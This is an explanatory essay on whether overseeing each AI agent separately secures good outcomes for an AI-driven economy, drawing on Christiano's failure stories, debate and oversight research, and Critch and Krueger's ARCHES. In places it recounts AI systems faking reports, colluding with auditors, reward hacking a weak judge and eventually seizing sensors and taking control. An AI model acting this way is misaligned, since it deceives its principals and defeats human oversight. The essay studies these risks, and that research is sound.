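# Whether overseeing each AI system individually secures good outcomes for the whole AI economy

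## What does it mean to oversee one AI system well, and what more is being asked of an economy?

Firms and governments increasingly hand work to AI agents, programs that plan and carry out a task over many steps with little human help. The person, firm or state that an agent works for is its principal, a term AI researchers borrowed from economics. Alignment is the degree to which a system does what its principal wants. Most AI safety research covers how to train a single system to do what the people it works for want, and how to check that it does. Less research covers what happens when many systems, each with its own principal, trade and compete with one another. In an AI economy, such systems would make most decisions about production, trade and investment. It is an open question whether supervising them one at a time would be enough to make that economy turn out well for people.

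### A purchasing agent and its director

*Agent-Native Applications* (2026), a paper on how to build software around AI agents, describes a purchasing agent that evaluates suppliers, negotiates with them and reorders stock. Routine reorders within set limits go through without human approval. If a supplier proposes an exclusive contract lasting several years, which the agent may not decide on alone, the software holds the agent's recommendation and sends it to the firm's procurement director. The director also receives the proposed terms, the evidence about the supplier, the market analysis and the rule that triggered the review, and can approve, reject or change the deal. A log records every evaluation, negotiating step and human decision. The firm can also review a whole quarter of the log for patterns that no single deal would reveal, such as unusually thin margins on deals with newly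 found suppliers.

This is individual oversight, where each AI system is supervised separately by or for its own principal. It is still individual oversight if the director brings in an auditor or uses other AI tools to read the log, as long as the reviewer answers to the firm and looks at the firm's own agent.

Suppose the agent moves the firm's order for metal castings from a foundry in a nearby town to a cheaper one overseas. Price, quality and delivery times all improve, and the director rightly signs. But the old foundry also trained most of the young machinists in its town, and other firms in the region turned to it when their own suppliers failed. The director's papers mention neither benefit. Each is an unmeasured value, something people care about that no price, score or reviewer records. Losing one customer probably does the foundry little harm, but losing forty in a year would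 close it. If each of those forty firms has its own agent and its own director, forty directors will have approved sensible contracts without any of them having considered the foundry's closure.

### Where the hope in individual oversight comes from

The alignment researcher Paul Christiano raised this kind of worry about measurement before today's agents existed. His essay *What failure looks like* (2019) starts from the fact that some goals are easier to measure than others. It is easier to measure a drop in reported crime than the amount of crime prevented, and easier to measure someone's wealth on paper than their effective control over resources. Trial and error on a huge scale helps much more with the measurable goals, so machine learning widens a gap that human institutions already have. In his account, people respond by building proxies, measurable stand-ins for what they care about,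 and for a while they can patch the proxies as faults appear. Eventually, improving the proxy stops serving the original goal. Companies that used to profit by serving customers instead profit by manipulating them and capturing regulators, and police forces reduce complaints by suppressing them. Christiano doubted that everybody would agree at any one moment that things had gone wrong, partly because people really would be getting richer for some time. The second half of the essay adds a separate danger, that training may produce systems that seek influence and behave well only as long as doing so benefits them.

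*Another (outer) alignment failure story* (2021), also by Christiano, applies the idea to a boom in automated factories, investment and defence. People can no longer tell a good factory design from a bad one, so they rely on results. Dividends arrive, products sell and cities stay safe in war games. Early on, an automated financial adviser puts its client into a Ponzi scheme, and a factory colludes with its auditors to report revenue that does not exist. The owners respond by penalising any result that later proves fraudulent, auditing the auditors and installing many more cameras, and these measures work for a long time. But machines come to design, build and guard the sensors, and people lose the ability to tell a real warning from a false one. Eventually the machines seize the sensors and data centres, and the reports stay perfect even though the humans are dead or powerless. Christiano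 presented this as a pessimistic variant, in which alignment is harder and the outcome worse than he expected, but society is more competent.

The disaster in the 2021 story happens because every machine works to make things look good to whoever judges it, and so fails its own principal. The client did not want a Ponzi scheme, and the factory's owner did not want invented revenue, but the overseer could not see the problem in time. One possible remedy is an overseer who can see what the system sees. Such an overseer would know that the revenue was fictitious, or that the camera was relaying a false picture, and would rate the plan lower. Training would then favour systems that produce real results over systems that produce convincing reports of them. If every firm had overseers this good, the disaster could not unfold as it does in the story. A simpler version of the same hope is that an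 economy full of faithful agents should resemble the present economy with better staff.

### How well people can oversee one system today

Scalable oversight methods let people judge AI systems' work that they could not assess unaided. In debate, two AI systems argue for opposing answers and a weaker judge, human or machine, picks a winner, on the theory that it is easier to see which argument is flawed than to find the answer from scratch. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) describes two further methods. Recursive reward modelling uses a hierarchy of AI evaluators ultimately based on human judgement, and process reward models score each step of reasoning as well as the conclusion. According to the same paper, it is premature to rank the methods for agents in real use, because open-ended work often lacks steps that anyone can mark right or wrong.

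Debate has the most encouraging recent results, though they are modest. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) asked non-experts to choose between two statements about little-known scientific and technological developments. They arranged for about half of the participants to start with a mistaken belief. Reading a debate raised accuracy from 41.3%, which is below the 50% expected from guessing, to 57.6%. Questioning a single AI adviser did not improve accuracy. Results were mixed when weaker AI models acted as judges, and in some settings debate made them less accurate. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) found that debate helped in three of five pairings of AI debater and AI judge. It helped only where the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers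 from wrong ones, and where the judge checked the critic's objections instead of just summarising them.

Debate can also help during training. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (reinforcement learning from AI feedback), Kenton, Janzer and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) trained a model on mathematics problems with a weaker AI model as its judge. Without a critic, the model learned to win the judge's approval with wrong answers, so its reward rose while its accuracy fell. This is a small-scale example of Christiano's worry. Adding a critic that attacked each solution kept the judge reliable for much longer and raised peak accuracy from about 72.6% to 74.7%. The researchers had to limit the critic to 150 words because an unrestricted critic won nearly every exchange by exploiting the judge's bias toward long answers.

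Oversight is less reliable when the overseen system is much stronger than its overseer. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels et al., 2025) estimates that oversight across a gap of 400 Elo points succeeds 51.7% of the time in debate and between 9.4% and 13.5% of the time in three other games. (Elo is the rating scale used in chess, on which a 400-point lead means roughly ten-to-one odds.) Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) covers a related problem, in which a weak model teaches a strong one and the score is the share of the performance gap between them that the strong model recovers. Two human researchers reached 23% on a pair of small models. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6, devising their own methods, reached 97%, but their best method produced no statistically significant gain on a full-sized production model. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield wrote in *Comprehension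 Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (October 2026) that they knew of no documented case in which a leading AI company used such oversight protocols in production.

Ordinary firms mostly rely on a person to check the AI's work. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a survey of 86 deployed agent systems, in which 68% ran for at most ten steps before someone intervened and 74% depended mainly on human evaluation. People are not especially good at this checking. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 participants supervised a coding agent that sometimes delivered a function with a planted error that the automatic checks missed. They fixed 28 of 71 such errors. In 34 of the 43 cases where they failed, they rated their confidence in the finished code at four or five out of five. Bodkin and colleagues argue that the quantity of AI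 output threatens to overwhelm reviewers long before the output becomes too difficult for experts to understand.

### What the claim says, and what "well overseen" might mean

Suppose all these defects were cured, and every director in every firm had the overseer of Christiano's remedy. We can then ask whether an economy goes well as a whole if every AI system in it is well overseen. Answering yes means inferring a property of the whole from a property of each part, a step known as composition. The step is sound for some properties, such as being made of steel, but not for others: a machine whose every part is light may weigh ten tonnes. Großmann (2026) argues in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* that alignment "does not generally compose", so systems that are each aligned can still form a harmful collective. Christiano's stories cannot settle the matter, because the machines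 in them were badly overseen. The answer must depend somehow on the number of principals and the number of systems, and Andrew Critch and David Krueger built a 2020 report on AI risk around those two numbers.

Much also depends on what a system must do to count as well overseen. Großmann repeats the philosopher Iason Gabriel's distinction between aligning a system with instructions, intentions, preferences, interests and values. Three distinct readings of "well overseen" matter for an economy.

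On the narrowest reading, overseeing a system well means making sure it follows its principal's instructions. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec*, which explains an earlier version of the company's public rules for its models, puts at the centre of those rules a "Chain of Command", a framework for deciding which instructions apply in a given situation. If oversight secures only this, it is hard to believe that overseeing each system secures good outcomes for the whole economy. Nobody instructed any of the forty purchasing agents to keep the foundry open, and an agent that paid extra to do so would have been disobedient.

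On a more generous reading, the system serves its principal's considered interests, meaning what the principal would want after learning the relevant facts and thinking them over. Such an agent would tell the director that the region was about to lose its only emergency supplier. She might then keep some orders at the foundry, but she might not if thirty-nine competitors were taking the cheaper offer and her orders alone could not save it. The claim is most plausible and most disputed on this reading, because well-informed principals have a reason to prevent losses that will affect them. The apprentices would gain less from such agents, since they may have none working for them.

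Finally, one might require that the system also weigh everyone else's interests. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) goes some way towards this in describing the values and behaviour that Anthropic intends for its Claude models, and the company's announcement of the document, *Claude's new constitution* (January 2026), ranks ethics above helpfulness where the two conflict. With agents like this throughout the economy, the claim comes much closer to being true, but partly because the definition of good oversight now contains much of the conclusion. The agent would sometimes turn down the best deal for its own firm, and a director who answers to the firm's shareholders would have some reason to correct it. An agent that cared about the town would also still need to know what the other thirty-nine agents were about to do, and good intentions would not supply that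 information.

### Three questions for the evidence

Evidence on the claim is easy to misread, because a bad result involving many AI systems may have nothing to do with how many there are. Three questions help sort the cases.

**Was each system doing what its principal wanted?** If one was not, individual oversight failed, and better oversight of that one system might have prevented the problem. The factory that colluded with its auditors is an example. Großmann warns against judging this by the outcome, since almost any harm can look "unintended" afterwards if nobody specified the relevant intention beforehand. He compares negligence law, in which a court asks what a person could have known at the time. For an AI system, the relevant evidence is the instruction or goal that the principal set before the system acted, under whichever of the three readings is being used.

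**Who was worse off from the joint result?** The losers may be the principals themselves, as when forty firms find they no longer have an emergency supplier. They may instead be outsiders, such as the apprentices, in which case the loss is an externality, meaning that it falls on someone other than the party who decides. Principals who lose have a motive to change what their agents do, while outsiders depend on a regulator, a court or someone's conscience. Some changes that alarm sellers turn out to be ordinary competition, which lowers prices for all buyers.

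**Would reviewing each system alone have caught the problem?** A fair test assumes a very good reviewer who has the agent's complete log and knows everything the agent knew, but can't see the other firms' systems. She would have caught the Ponzi scheme, and she would also catch a slow drift in one agent's dealings over a quarter. But she would approve the castings contract, and so would her thirty-nine counterparts, unless an agent's own log showed that the other orders were leaving too.

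## Why did Critch and Krueger think that one person overseeing one system is not enough?

In *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, Andrew Critch and David Krueger (2020) asked how technical AI research could lower the risk of human extinction. Critch was then at the Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley, and Krueger was at the Mila institute in Montreal. They chose extinction partly because people can agree on what it is and that it would be bad, and they left aside futures in which humans survive without flourishing. The closure of a foundry is a far smaller harm than they had in mind, but most of their reasoning about who oversees what does not depend on the size of the loss.

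### Four cases of delegation

Critch and Krueger sort cases in which people delegate tasks to AI systems first by the number of people delegating and then by the number of systems.

- Single/single: a procurement director delegates to one purchasing agent.
- Single/multi: the same firm runs a purchasing agent, a scheduling agent and a warehouse agent.
- Multi/single: five towns share one system that decides how much water each may draw from a reservoir.
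- Multi/multi: forty firms each run a purchasing agent, and all the agents deal with the same foundries.

A firm or a government counts as one principal if it is united enough for a system to treat it as one person. Critch and Krueger did not specify when a firm or government is that united. They counted systems as separate when each processed a lot of information internally and exchanged relatively little with the others.

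Critch and Krueger preferred the term "delegation" to "alignment" because "alignment" becomes ambiguous when there are more systems. It is fairly clear what it means for one system to be aligned with one person. With several systems, it could mean that each is aligned with its own principal or that the whole collection is aligned with someone, and an economy could meet the first standard without meeting the second.

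### What an overseer has to be able to do

Successful delegation requires three human abilities, which Critch and Krueger illustrate with a chief executive, Alice, and her employee Bob. Alice needs comprehension, which means understanding how Bob works and what he is likely to do. She needs instruction, which means telling him what she wants in a way he will interpret correctly. She also needs control, such as the ability to cancel his building pass or fire him, for when the other two fail. With an AI system, control includes shutting it down, repairing it or dismantling it.

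Comprehension is harder with several systems because the overseer has to understand how they affect one another as well as how each one works. Two agents may exchange messages that no person can read, or end up competing in ways that neither designer planned. When there are several principals, each principal may understand its own system perfectly but know almost nothing about the others.

Critch and Krueger point out that instructing several systems to serve one person together is a different problem from instructing each to do so on its own, because the systems can interfere with one another. Even within a single firm, a warehouse agent may clear out stock that a purchasing agent has just bought at a discount. A separate coordinating system might help. When there are several principals, they may also want different things, and then someone has to settle what the instruction is before any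 system can follow it.

Control suffers most from scale. Switching off a faulty machine works well until the machine runs something like food distribution, when stopping it would do more harm than any government could accept. Critch and Krueger give the internet as an example of a machine that has no owner and that nobody can easily shut down by legitimate means. In the multi/multi case, each director can switch off only her own agent, not the whole market.

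### The multiplicity thesis

Critch and Krueger doubted that there would be much time to deal with the other cases after solving the single/single case. According to their multiplicity thesis, soon after one principal can delegate effectively to one powerful system, others will probably have incentives to seek a share of control, and the creators or other institutions will probably have incentives to replicate the system.

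Suppose one company has such a system. Outsiders who see how much it could affect them will want to own it or share control of it. Its creators may also fall out over what to do with it, perhaps because they never expected to succeed and so never settled the question. Either development would give the system several principals instead of one. The number of systems can also grow, because the company can earn money by selling copies, and rival research groups that see what the system can do have reasons to build their own.

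All four pressures have since acted on frontier models (the most capable general-purpose models of their time), but the results do not always match the thesis.

Outsiders did seek influence over AI developers. Microsoft invested in OpenAI, and Amazon and Google invested in Anthropic. In 2024 the European Union adopted an AI Act that places duties on providers of general-purpose models. These outsiders mostly gained financial stakes and legal powers, and much less say in what a model does from day to day.

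The creators disagreed as well. Dario Amodei and several colleagues left OpenAI around the end of 2020 and founded Anthropic. In November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, and reinstated him within days. Critch and Krueger expected disagreement to produce several principals for one system, but the 2020 split produced a second developer and eventually a rival line of models.

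OpenAI announced a commercial service for its language models on 11 June 2020, the date printed on ARCHES. Most customers rent access to a model that runs on computers under the developer's control, so the developer can still monitor, change or withdraw it. A few companies therefore have some control over a great many agents with different principals. This control does not extend to open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run.

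Rivals quickly replicated OpenAI's o1, a model trained to reason at length before answering. OpenAI previewed o1 in September 2024, and the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight model with similar results in mathematics and programming, in January 2025. In late 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all sell models at or near the frontier.

The thesis has therefore held up well as a forecast of incentives, which is all its wording strictly covers. Many principals and many systems arrived sooner than it forecast, before anyone could delegate reliably to one system, as the weak results on human checking show. The record is weaker evidence about a system powerful enough to give its owner a decisive advantage. The owner might keep such a system for itself, which would stop the sale of copies, but rivals would still have strong reasons to build their own.

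### How progress on one system can make matters worse

Critch and Krueger distinguish the benefits of research on single/single delegation, in which one person delegates to one AI system, from the benefits of deploying it. The research helps researchers study many systems, but deployment could do harm as well as good if many users and systems soon interact. Suppose a breakthrough makes individual systems dependable, and companies release several of them to serve different customers. The designers have tested each system with its own user, but they have not accounted for how all these users and systems would affect one another. People usually correct such errors after release, but they could not correct one that caused human extinction.

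Critch and Krueger listed other side effects too. Developers who trust their systems may be more willing to deploy them in a race. People who rely on the systems may lose skills, and methods that work on weak systems may create false confidence about strong ones. Critch and Krueger still valued alignment research. They called aligning one system with one person "the first and simplest prerequisite", and thought that more complicated arrangements would probably fail without it.

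### Disasters with no single author

Critch and Krueger worried most about what they call prepotent AI. Deploying it would transform the Earth at least as much as humanity has so far, and no group of humans could stop or reverse the change, even if everyone in the group agreed to try. Prepotent AI need not be more intelligent than people in every respect or consist of a single machine.

Critch and Krueger classify the routes to an unsurvivable outcome by first asking whether one development team was primarily responsible for the technology. If no team was, they call the route uncoordinated development. In their example, Group A deploys a powerful system that manages machine-learning work online but lacks one key cognitive ability. At about the same time, Group B publishes an algorithm. Group A's system finds it, uses it to gain the missing ability and becomes prepotent. Neither group built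 the dangerous system alone, and each may have had good local reasons to carry on even if some of its members saw the risk. Critch and Krueger compare this to countries that keep emitting carbon and warn of a gradual build-up of "AI pollution".

The example is weaker evidence against individual oversight than it looks, because Group A's system acquired the new ability itself. A very good reviewer with the system's complete log might have seen that happen and stopped it.

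Another of their scenarios is harder to answer in this way. Autonomous corporations start in finance, logistics and manufacturing, then move into mining and forestry, and supply one another. If some combination of them can sustain and expand an economy without people, humans lose the bargaining power they had as necessary trading partners. The machine economy as a whole would then be prepotent, although nobody had decided to build it. No single company's log would necessarily show when this happened. A year later, Critch expanded the idea into his Production Web story.

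### Would people coordinate in time?

People might still manage a multi/multi world. Critch and Krueger set out an optimistic view in which people and institutions with good single/single systems coordinate by ordinary, non-technical means. Governments agreed the Montreal Protocol in 1987 to end production of CFCs, which damage the ozone layer, only 14 years after scientists discovered the damage. The Internet Engineering Task Force, which has no formal hierarchy, created and governs the internet's technical standards by "rough consensus and running code". If people can coordinate as well with AI, there is no urgent need to prepare technical solutions for the multi/multi case.

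In the pessimistic view, coordination comes too late unless researchers prepare for it. Critch and Krueger cite the stock market's "flash crash" of 2010, in which competing traders' algorithms interacted, and the First World War, when commanders had machine guns and mustard gas but outdated tactics. They also imagine that ten years from now half of humanity could think a thousand times faster. Science and diplomacy might advance enormously, but the industries that sped up most might be polluting ones, and many more people might try to seize power.

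Critch and Krueger judged it wise to work out the technical challenges of multi/multi delegation before the world becomes unstable enough to need the answers. This was a value judgement, and they declined to predict which view would prove right. They wrote that pessimism is most useful when it helps prevent the outcome it predicts. This precautionary view is easier to defend than a forecast, but it is also a weaker claim. The historical cases mainly bear on how fast institutions adapt, because none of them shows what happens when every party has a faithful and very capable adviser.

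### The research they recommended

Of the 29 research directions in ARCHES, twelve concern one principal with one system, eight concern one principal with several systems, and nine involve several principals.

The research direction closest to the problem of an AI economy is interpretable hierarchical reporting. Critch and Krueger imagine near-prepotent systems making many deals that enrich their users in the short term, and ask who could oversee the net effect on pollution or resource use. Governments have done this partly by inspecting the records people leave when they do business with one another. If AI systems leave no such records, governments and firms must either insist on more human involvement and give up some profit, or accept a long-term risk of losing control. Critch and Krueger suggest having AI systems in "middle management" roles write reports that people can understand, to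 make close oversight easier.

In a related proposal, systems low in a hierarchy refer uncertain decisions upwards, and people answer at most levels instead of only at the top. Critch and Krueger compare this to auditing. California requires charities with revenue of at least $2 million a year to hire an independent auditor, because a state office that tried to audit every organisation would soon be overwhelmed.

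Other directions deal with relations between the systems:

- Rigorous coordination models would extend the mathematics of a single decision-maker to a team. One starting point is a model in which several agents pursue a common reward while each sees only part of the situation. The theory would also need to cover communication and norms.
- Interpretable machine language would keep messages between systems readable. A person might occasionally read them and penalise unclear ones, although training systems to satisfy the reader could teach them to mislead her.
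- Relationship detection would warn developers of unexpected conflicts or coalitions. If the relationships proved too complex to manage, that would be a reason to build at most one very powerful system, or none.
- Purpose inheritance would ensure that when one system creates another, the new one still serves the original purpose.

Critch and Krueger wanted AI systems that several principals with different politics and backgrounds could oversee together. They hoped shared oversight would weaken the incentive to race and restrain any one party inclined to take risks. One of their research directions covers ways for several parties to share control over a system's execution. Another covers equilibria, or long-run patterns of behaviour among many systems, that are compatible with human life. They also noted possible harms from each direction. For instance, better coordination methods could help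 machines coordinate with one another and leave people out.

### Critch's view after ARCHES

In November 2020, writing on his own, Critch took a sharper position in *Some AI research areas and their relevance to existential safety* (Critch, 2020). He scored ten established fields by how much new work in them would help prevent an existential catastrophe, and described the scores as entirely subjective. Preference learning, which teaches systems what people want, received 1 out of 10. Interpretability received 8, as did research on holding people and institutions accountable for their machine-learning systems. Computational social choice, which studies algorithms for group decisions, received 7. Multi-agent reinforcement learning received only 2, even though it deals with many systems, because he expected companies to use it mainly to deploy fleets of fast-moving machines.

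Preference learning scored low because Critch thought it would most likely be used to model consumers well enough to sell them products and advertisements. He also thought that progress in alignment would bring powerful systems into use sooner and leave less time to agree treaties on them. He argued for computational social choice because he expected an "alignment revolution", in which developers would face strong pressure to sell powerful systems that reliably serve individual users. He expected these systems to spread widely, though he allowed that he might be wrong. Society would then become too complicated for people to follow, and they would struggle to hold the international economy accountable for their well-being. Other algorithms would have to do some of that work, because events would move too fast for people to monitor. Governments seldom demand what engineers say is impossible,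 so Critch wanted researchers to have methods ready before the demand arose. He opposed leaving the problem to future AI systems because people who had not studied it could not check the answers.

He also calculated how scale affects risk. Suppose people carry out some AI-related operation a million times, and each instance has the same independent probability *p* of avoiding catastrophe. To be even 55% sure that all of them are safe, *p* to the power of 1,000,000 must equal 0.55, so *p* must be about 99.99994%. Better oversight of each operation would help here, but it helps less with harm that accumulates. If society can bear 100 units of damage, each of the million operations may add only 0.0001 units on average (the post gives 0.00001, apparently a slip), an amount that a reviewer looking at one operation will hardly notice.

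In the comments on Critch's post, Paul Christiano questioned whether Critch's argument made alignment research less important. He argued that aligned systems could serve organisations as well as individuals, represent people in markets and democracies, and help them draft agreements. Critch replied that "turning up the volume" on everyone's individual agency would not automatically make society healthier, and might only speed up a destructive process. He wanted systems that fit into society, with a structure that outsiders could see was fair and beneficial. By then he thought an existential catastrophe was most likely to come from causes other than individual systems being misaligned with their users or creators.

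Krueger argued along similar lines in a later talk, *Sociotechnical AI safety*. He asked what would happen if everybody woke up a thousand times smarter, and doubted that present laws and norms would be sufficient. He thought aligning AI with its users might lead to something like anarchy, while aligning it with its developers would concentrate power in their hands. He allowed that society might adapt if the change were smooth enough.

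In June 2024 Critch argued in *Safety isn't safety without a social model* that no technical advance in AI safety is safe in itself. An obedient system can help its user build a dangerous one. Tools for understanding models help developers work faster, and companies quickly turn improvements in alignment into products. Researchers therefore need an explicit picture of who will use their results and how. One reader objected that work on obedience could still reduce risk on average, even if it also brought powerful AI sooner.

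Much of that essay is about what people do with systems that obey them, not about harmful interaction between the systems. Stephen Casper separates these problems in *Reframing AI safety as a neverending institutional challenge*, where he writes that alignment can be sufficient for safety only if no catastrophe results from systemic effects and the people in control are reliably benevolent and responsible. A drug cartel with an obedient chemist would violate the second condition, but the example of the forty firms and their foundry concerns the first, since every director may be decent and careful.

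Critch returned to systemic effects in October 2024 with *My theory of change for working in AI healthtech*, where he described a form of extinction that is "multipolar, gradual, and effectively consensual for at least a small fraction of humans". Companies would automate one industry after another until the automated industries could sustain an economy without people. This is difficult for individual oversight to catch because some people consent to it. If an owner chooses to automate a plant and the system does so as asked, a reviewer who compares the system's conduct with the owner's wishes will find nothing wrong.

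## How can correct decisions by every system add up to a result that nobody wants?

In Critch's account of gradual automation, a reviewer finds nothing wrong because each step had an owner who wanted it. A reviewer of each system can also find nothing wrong when every owner dislikes the final result. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what other people choose, has a simple example of this.

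### Ten firms with faithful managers

In a simple example, ten firms supply one another with parts. Each has an AI manager that is perfectly faithful to the firm's owners, meaning that it serves their considered interests and makes no mistakes. The manager can wait for a person to check each major decision, or it can act at once. A firm that drops these checks earns an extra $3 million a year, but it also makes the industry harder for people to follow and to correct when something goes wrong. The owners of all ten firms care about this. Each time a firm drops its checks, the owners of every firm, including its own, suffer a harm that is as bad for them as losing $1 million a year.

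A manager that acts fast gains 3 for its owners and loses them 1, a net gain of 2. The other nine firms may also be imposing losses on its owners, but this manager's choice doesn't affect them.

| Other firms acting fast | Owners' result if this manager keeps the checks | Owners' result if it acts fast |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 2 |
| 3 | −3 | −1 |
| 6 | −6 | −4 |
| 9 | −9 | −7 |

Acting fast is better by 2 in every row. Economists call such a choice a dominant strategy because it is best whatever the others do. All ten managers therefore act fast, and each firm's owners end up with 3 − 10 = −7. If all ten managers had kept their checks, each firm's owners would have ended up with 0.

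The early results would look encouraging. The first firm to drop its checks ends up at 2, and when a second follows, both are at 1. The firms that dropped their checks don't fall below where they started until a fourth joins them, and by then a firm that goes back to checking loses another 2.

If each of the ten managers had a reviewer as good as the one described earlier, the result would be the same. Each reviewer would see that her firm's owners are unhappy at −7, but that they would be at −9 if their manager had kept the checks, so she would approve the decision to drop them. All the owners would prefer the result in which every manager keeps the checks, but no single manager could have chosen it.

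The example assumes that the ten managers have no flaws, a condition that no experiment has yet established for real agents. Großmann cites several studies in which groups of AI agents behaved worse than their members did alone, but he concedes that none of them established that the agents were perfectly aligned to begin with. A sceptic can therefore blame the bad results on flaws in the individual agents. The example proves that faithful systems can produce a result all their principals dislike, but it doesn't show how often this happens.

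### When the trap closes

How often it happens depends on three quantities. Let *g* be the private gain from acting fast, *c* the cost that one firm's action imposes on each firm's owners, and *n* the number of firms. Acting fast changes a firm's own result by *g* − *c*, so a faithful manager does it whenever *g* is greater than *c*. If everyone does it, each firm ends up with *g* − *nc*, which is a loss whenever *g* is less than *nc*. The firms are therefore in trouble when

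*c* < *g* < *nc*.

With a gain of 3 and a cost of 1, two firms that both act fast end up with 1 each, and three break even. With four or more, they all lose. The same equally faithful managers can therefore do well in a small industry and badly in a large one. A single owner of all ten firms would keep the checks because the full cost of 10 exceeds the gain of 3. Any bloc of four or more firms that decided as one would also keep them.

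In practice, the damage is seldom this regular. If it were slight at first and severe only after most firms had switched, the last few might have good reason not to switch.

*The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) describes a case with the same structure, in which the shared loss is customers' spending. Each firm in an industry chooses what share of its tasks to automate with AI. Every automated task saves the firm *s*, the difference between a worker's wage and the cost of the AI. But the displaced worker has less to spend, and the industry loses sales worth *ℓ*. With *N* similar firms sharing the market, the firm that automated the task bears only *ℓ*/*N* of that loss. If installing the AI costs nothing, this is the ten-firm example again, with *s* as the gain and *ℓ*/*N* as the cost to each firm. When *s* lies between *ℓ*/*N* and *ℓ*, every firm replaces its whole workforce,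 and every firm would have made more profit if none had automated.

The result is less stark when some tasks are harder to automate than others. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas suppose that the cost of automating one more task rises in proportion to the share already automated, at a rate *k*. Each firm then automates a share (*s* − *ℓ*/*N*)/*k* of its tasks, whereas the share that maximises the firms' combined profits is (*s* − *ℓ*)/*k*. In their illustration, AI costs 30% of the wage, workers spend half their income on the industry's products, and displaced workers recover 30% of their lost income. The saving (*s*) is then 70% of a wage and the lost sales (*ℓ*) are 35%. With ten firms, and *k* equal to the wage, each firm automates 66.5% of its tasks, although combined profits would be highest at 35%. Automation raises each firm's profits by about 1.2% of its original wage bill, when it could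 have raised them by 6.1%. With a very large number of firms, the extra profit disappears.

Every firm in this model can see exactly how layoffs reduce sales, so better forecasts would change nothing. More productive AI makes the problem worse, because each firm expects to gain market share by automating further. When all of them do so, these gains cancel out and only the extra layoffs remain.

The model is better evidence about the firms' predicament than about society's. It adds up profits and wages but leaves out what buyers gain when weaker demand lowers prices, so part of the firms' loss may be a gain to buyers of the kind competition ordinarily brings. Its result also depends on displaced workers staying poorer. If they soon found equally well-paid work, *ℓ* would be close to zero and the problem would disappear. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas acknowledge that labour markets have mostly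 corrected themselves this way in the past.

### Changing the agreement or the managers

Two changes to the ten-firm example would bring every firm back to 0. One is an enforceable agreement in which all ten firms promise to keep their checks and any firm that breaks the promise pays a penalty of more than 2. A firm would then no longer gain by acting fast, so managers exactly as loyal as before would keep the checks. Without the penalty, the promise changes nothing, because a firm still gains 2 by breaking it, whether or not the others keep theirs.

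The other change is to have each manager weigh the interests of all ten firms' owners equally, which is the third reading of "well overseen". Each manager then compares a gain of 3 with a total cost of 10 and keeps the checks. The managers don't have to be fully impartial. Dropping the checks brings a firm's own owners a net gain of 2 and costs the other owners 9 in total, so a manager keeps the checks if it gives each other owner's interests more than two-ninths of the weight it gives its own owners' interests. In an industry of 1,000 firms, about one five-hundredth would be enough.

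However, this works only if most managers are impartial. If one impartial manager works among nine loyal ones, the nine act fast while the impartial one keeps its checks. Its owners end up at −9 and the owners of the other firms at −6. Its restraint leaves the other firms 9 better off in total and its own owners only 2 worse off. But because its owners get the worst result in the industry while their competitors benefit, they have a reason to retrain or replace it. A developer that sold only impartial managers would face the same problem, because its customers could buy from someone else.

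### A loss that nobody sees and a loss that nobody can stop

The owners in the example face a coordination gap, in which everybody can see the loss but nobody can stop it alone. The directors in the story of the foundry had a different problem, which responds to different remedies. They did not know what they were losing, because in a measurement gap the overseer cannot see the loss.

The size of the private gain determines which defect matters. We can show this by comparing a manager that overlooks the loss with one that sees it, again with ten firms and a cost of 1 to each.

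| Private gain from acting fast | Manager that overlooks the loss | Manager that sees the loss | Best for all ten firms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Acts fast | Keeps the checks | Keep the checks |
| 3 | Acts fast | Acts fast | Keep the checks |
| 12 | Acts fast | Acts fast | Act fast |

When the gain is 0.5, the only problem is measurement. Each firm loses its owners more than it earns them, and it stops once somebody shows the manager the loss. When the gain is 3, a manager who sees the loss still expects a benefit of 2 from acting fast, instead of 3, and carries on. When the gain is 12, dropping the checks is worth it for the ten firms together, even though something of value is lost.

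Economists have long studied measurement gaps, mostly in the work of employees. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, considered jobs with several parts, only some of which the employer can measure. One of their examples was a proposal to pay teachers according to pupils' test scores. Critics feared that teachers would neglect curiosity, creative thinking and good writing to drill the basic skills being tested.

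In their model, a worker divides effort among several tasks. The employer pays a fixed sum plus a rate for each measured result, and chooses the rates to make the following as large as possible:

*B*(*t*) − *C*(*t*) − ½*r* **α**ᵀΣ**α**.

Here *t* is the worker's effort on each task, *B* is the benefit to the employer and *C* is the cost of the effort to the worker. The last term is the cost of making the worker's income uncertain. It grows with the worker's dislike of risk (*r*), the pay rates (**α**) and the noise in the measurements (Σ). The worker chooses the effort that leaves them best off under those rates. If the employer cannot measure a task at all, it cannot usefully pay a rate for that task, and a higher rate on any other task draws effort away from the unmeasured one.

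In a much simplified example, a machine operator works ten hours. Each hour spent on output is worth 5 to the firm. Each of the first four hours spent caring for the machine is worth 8, and any further care is worth nothing. The firm can measure output but not care. If it pays by the piece, the operator spends all ten hours on output, which is worth 50. If it pays a fixed wage and the operator divides the time sensibly, the firm gets six hours of output and four of care, worth 62. But an operator with no bonus may slacken. If the operator worked only seven hours, three on output and four on care, the firm would get 47, less than it would get with piece rates.

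Holmstrom and Milgrom's general result is that the harder it is to measure one task, the weaker the incentives should be on other tasks that compete with it for attention. They thought this might explain why so many employees receive fixed wages even when some of their output is easy to count. They also found that an employer can do better by giving the tasks that are easy to measure to one person, with strong incentives, and the rest to another.

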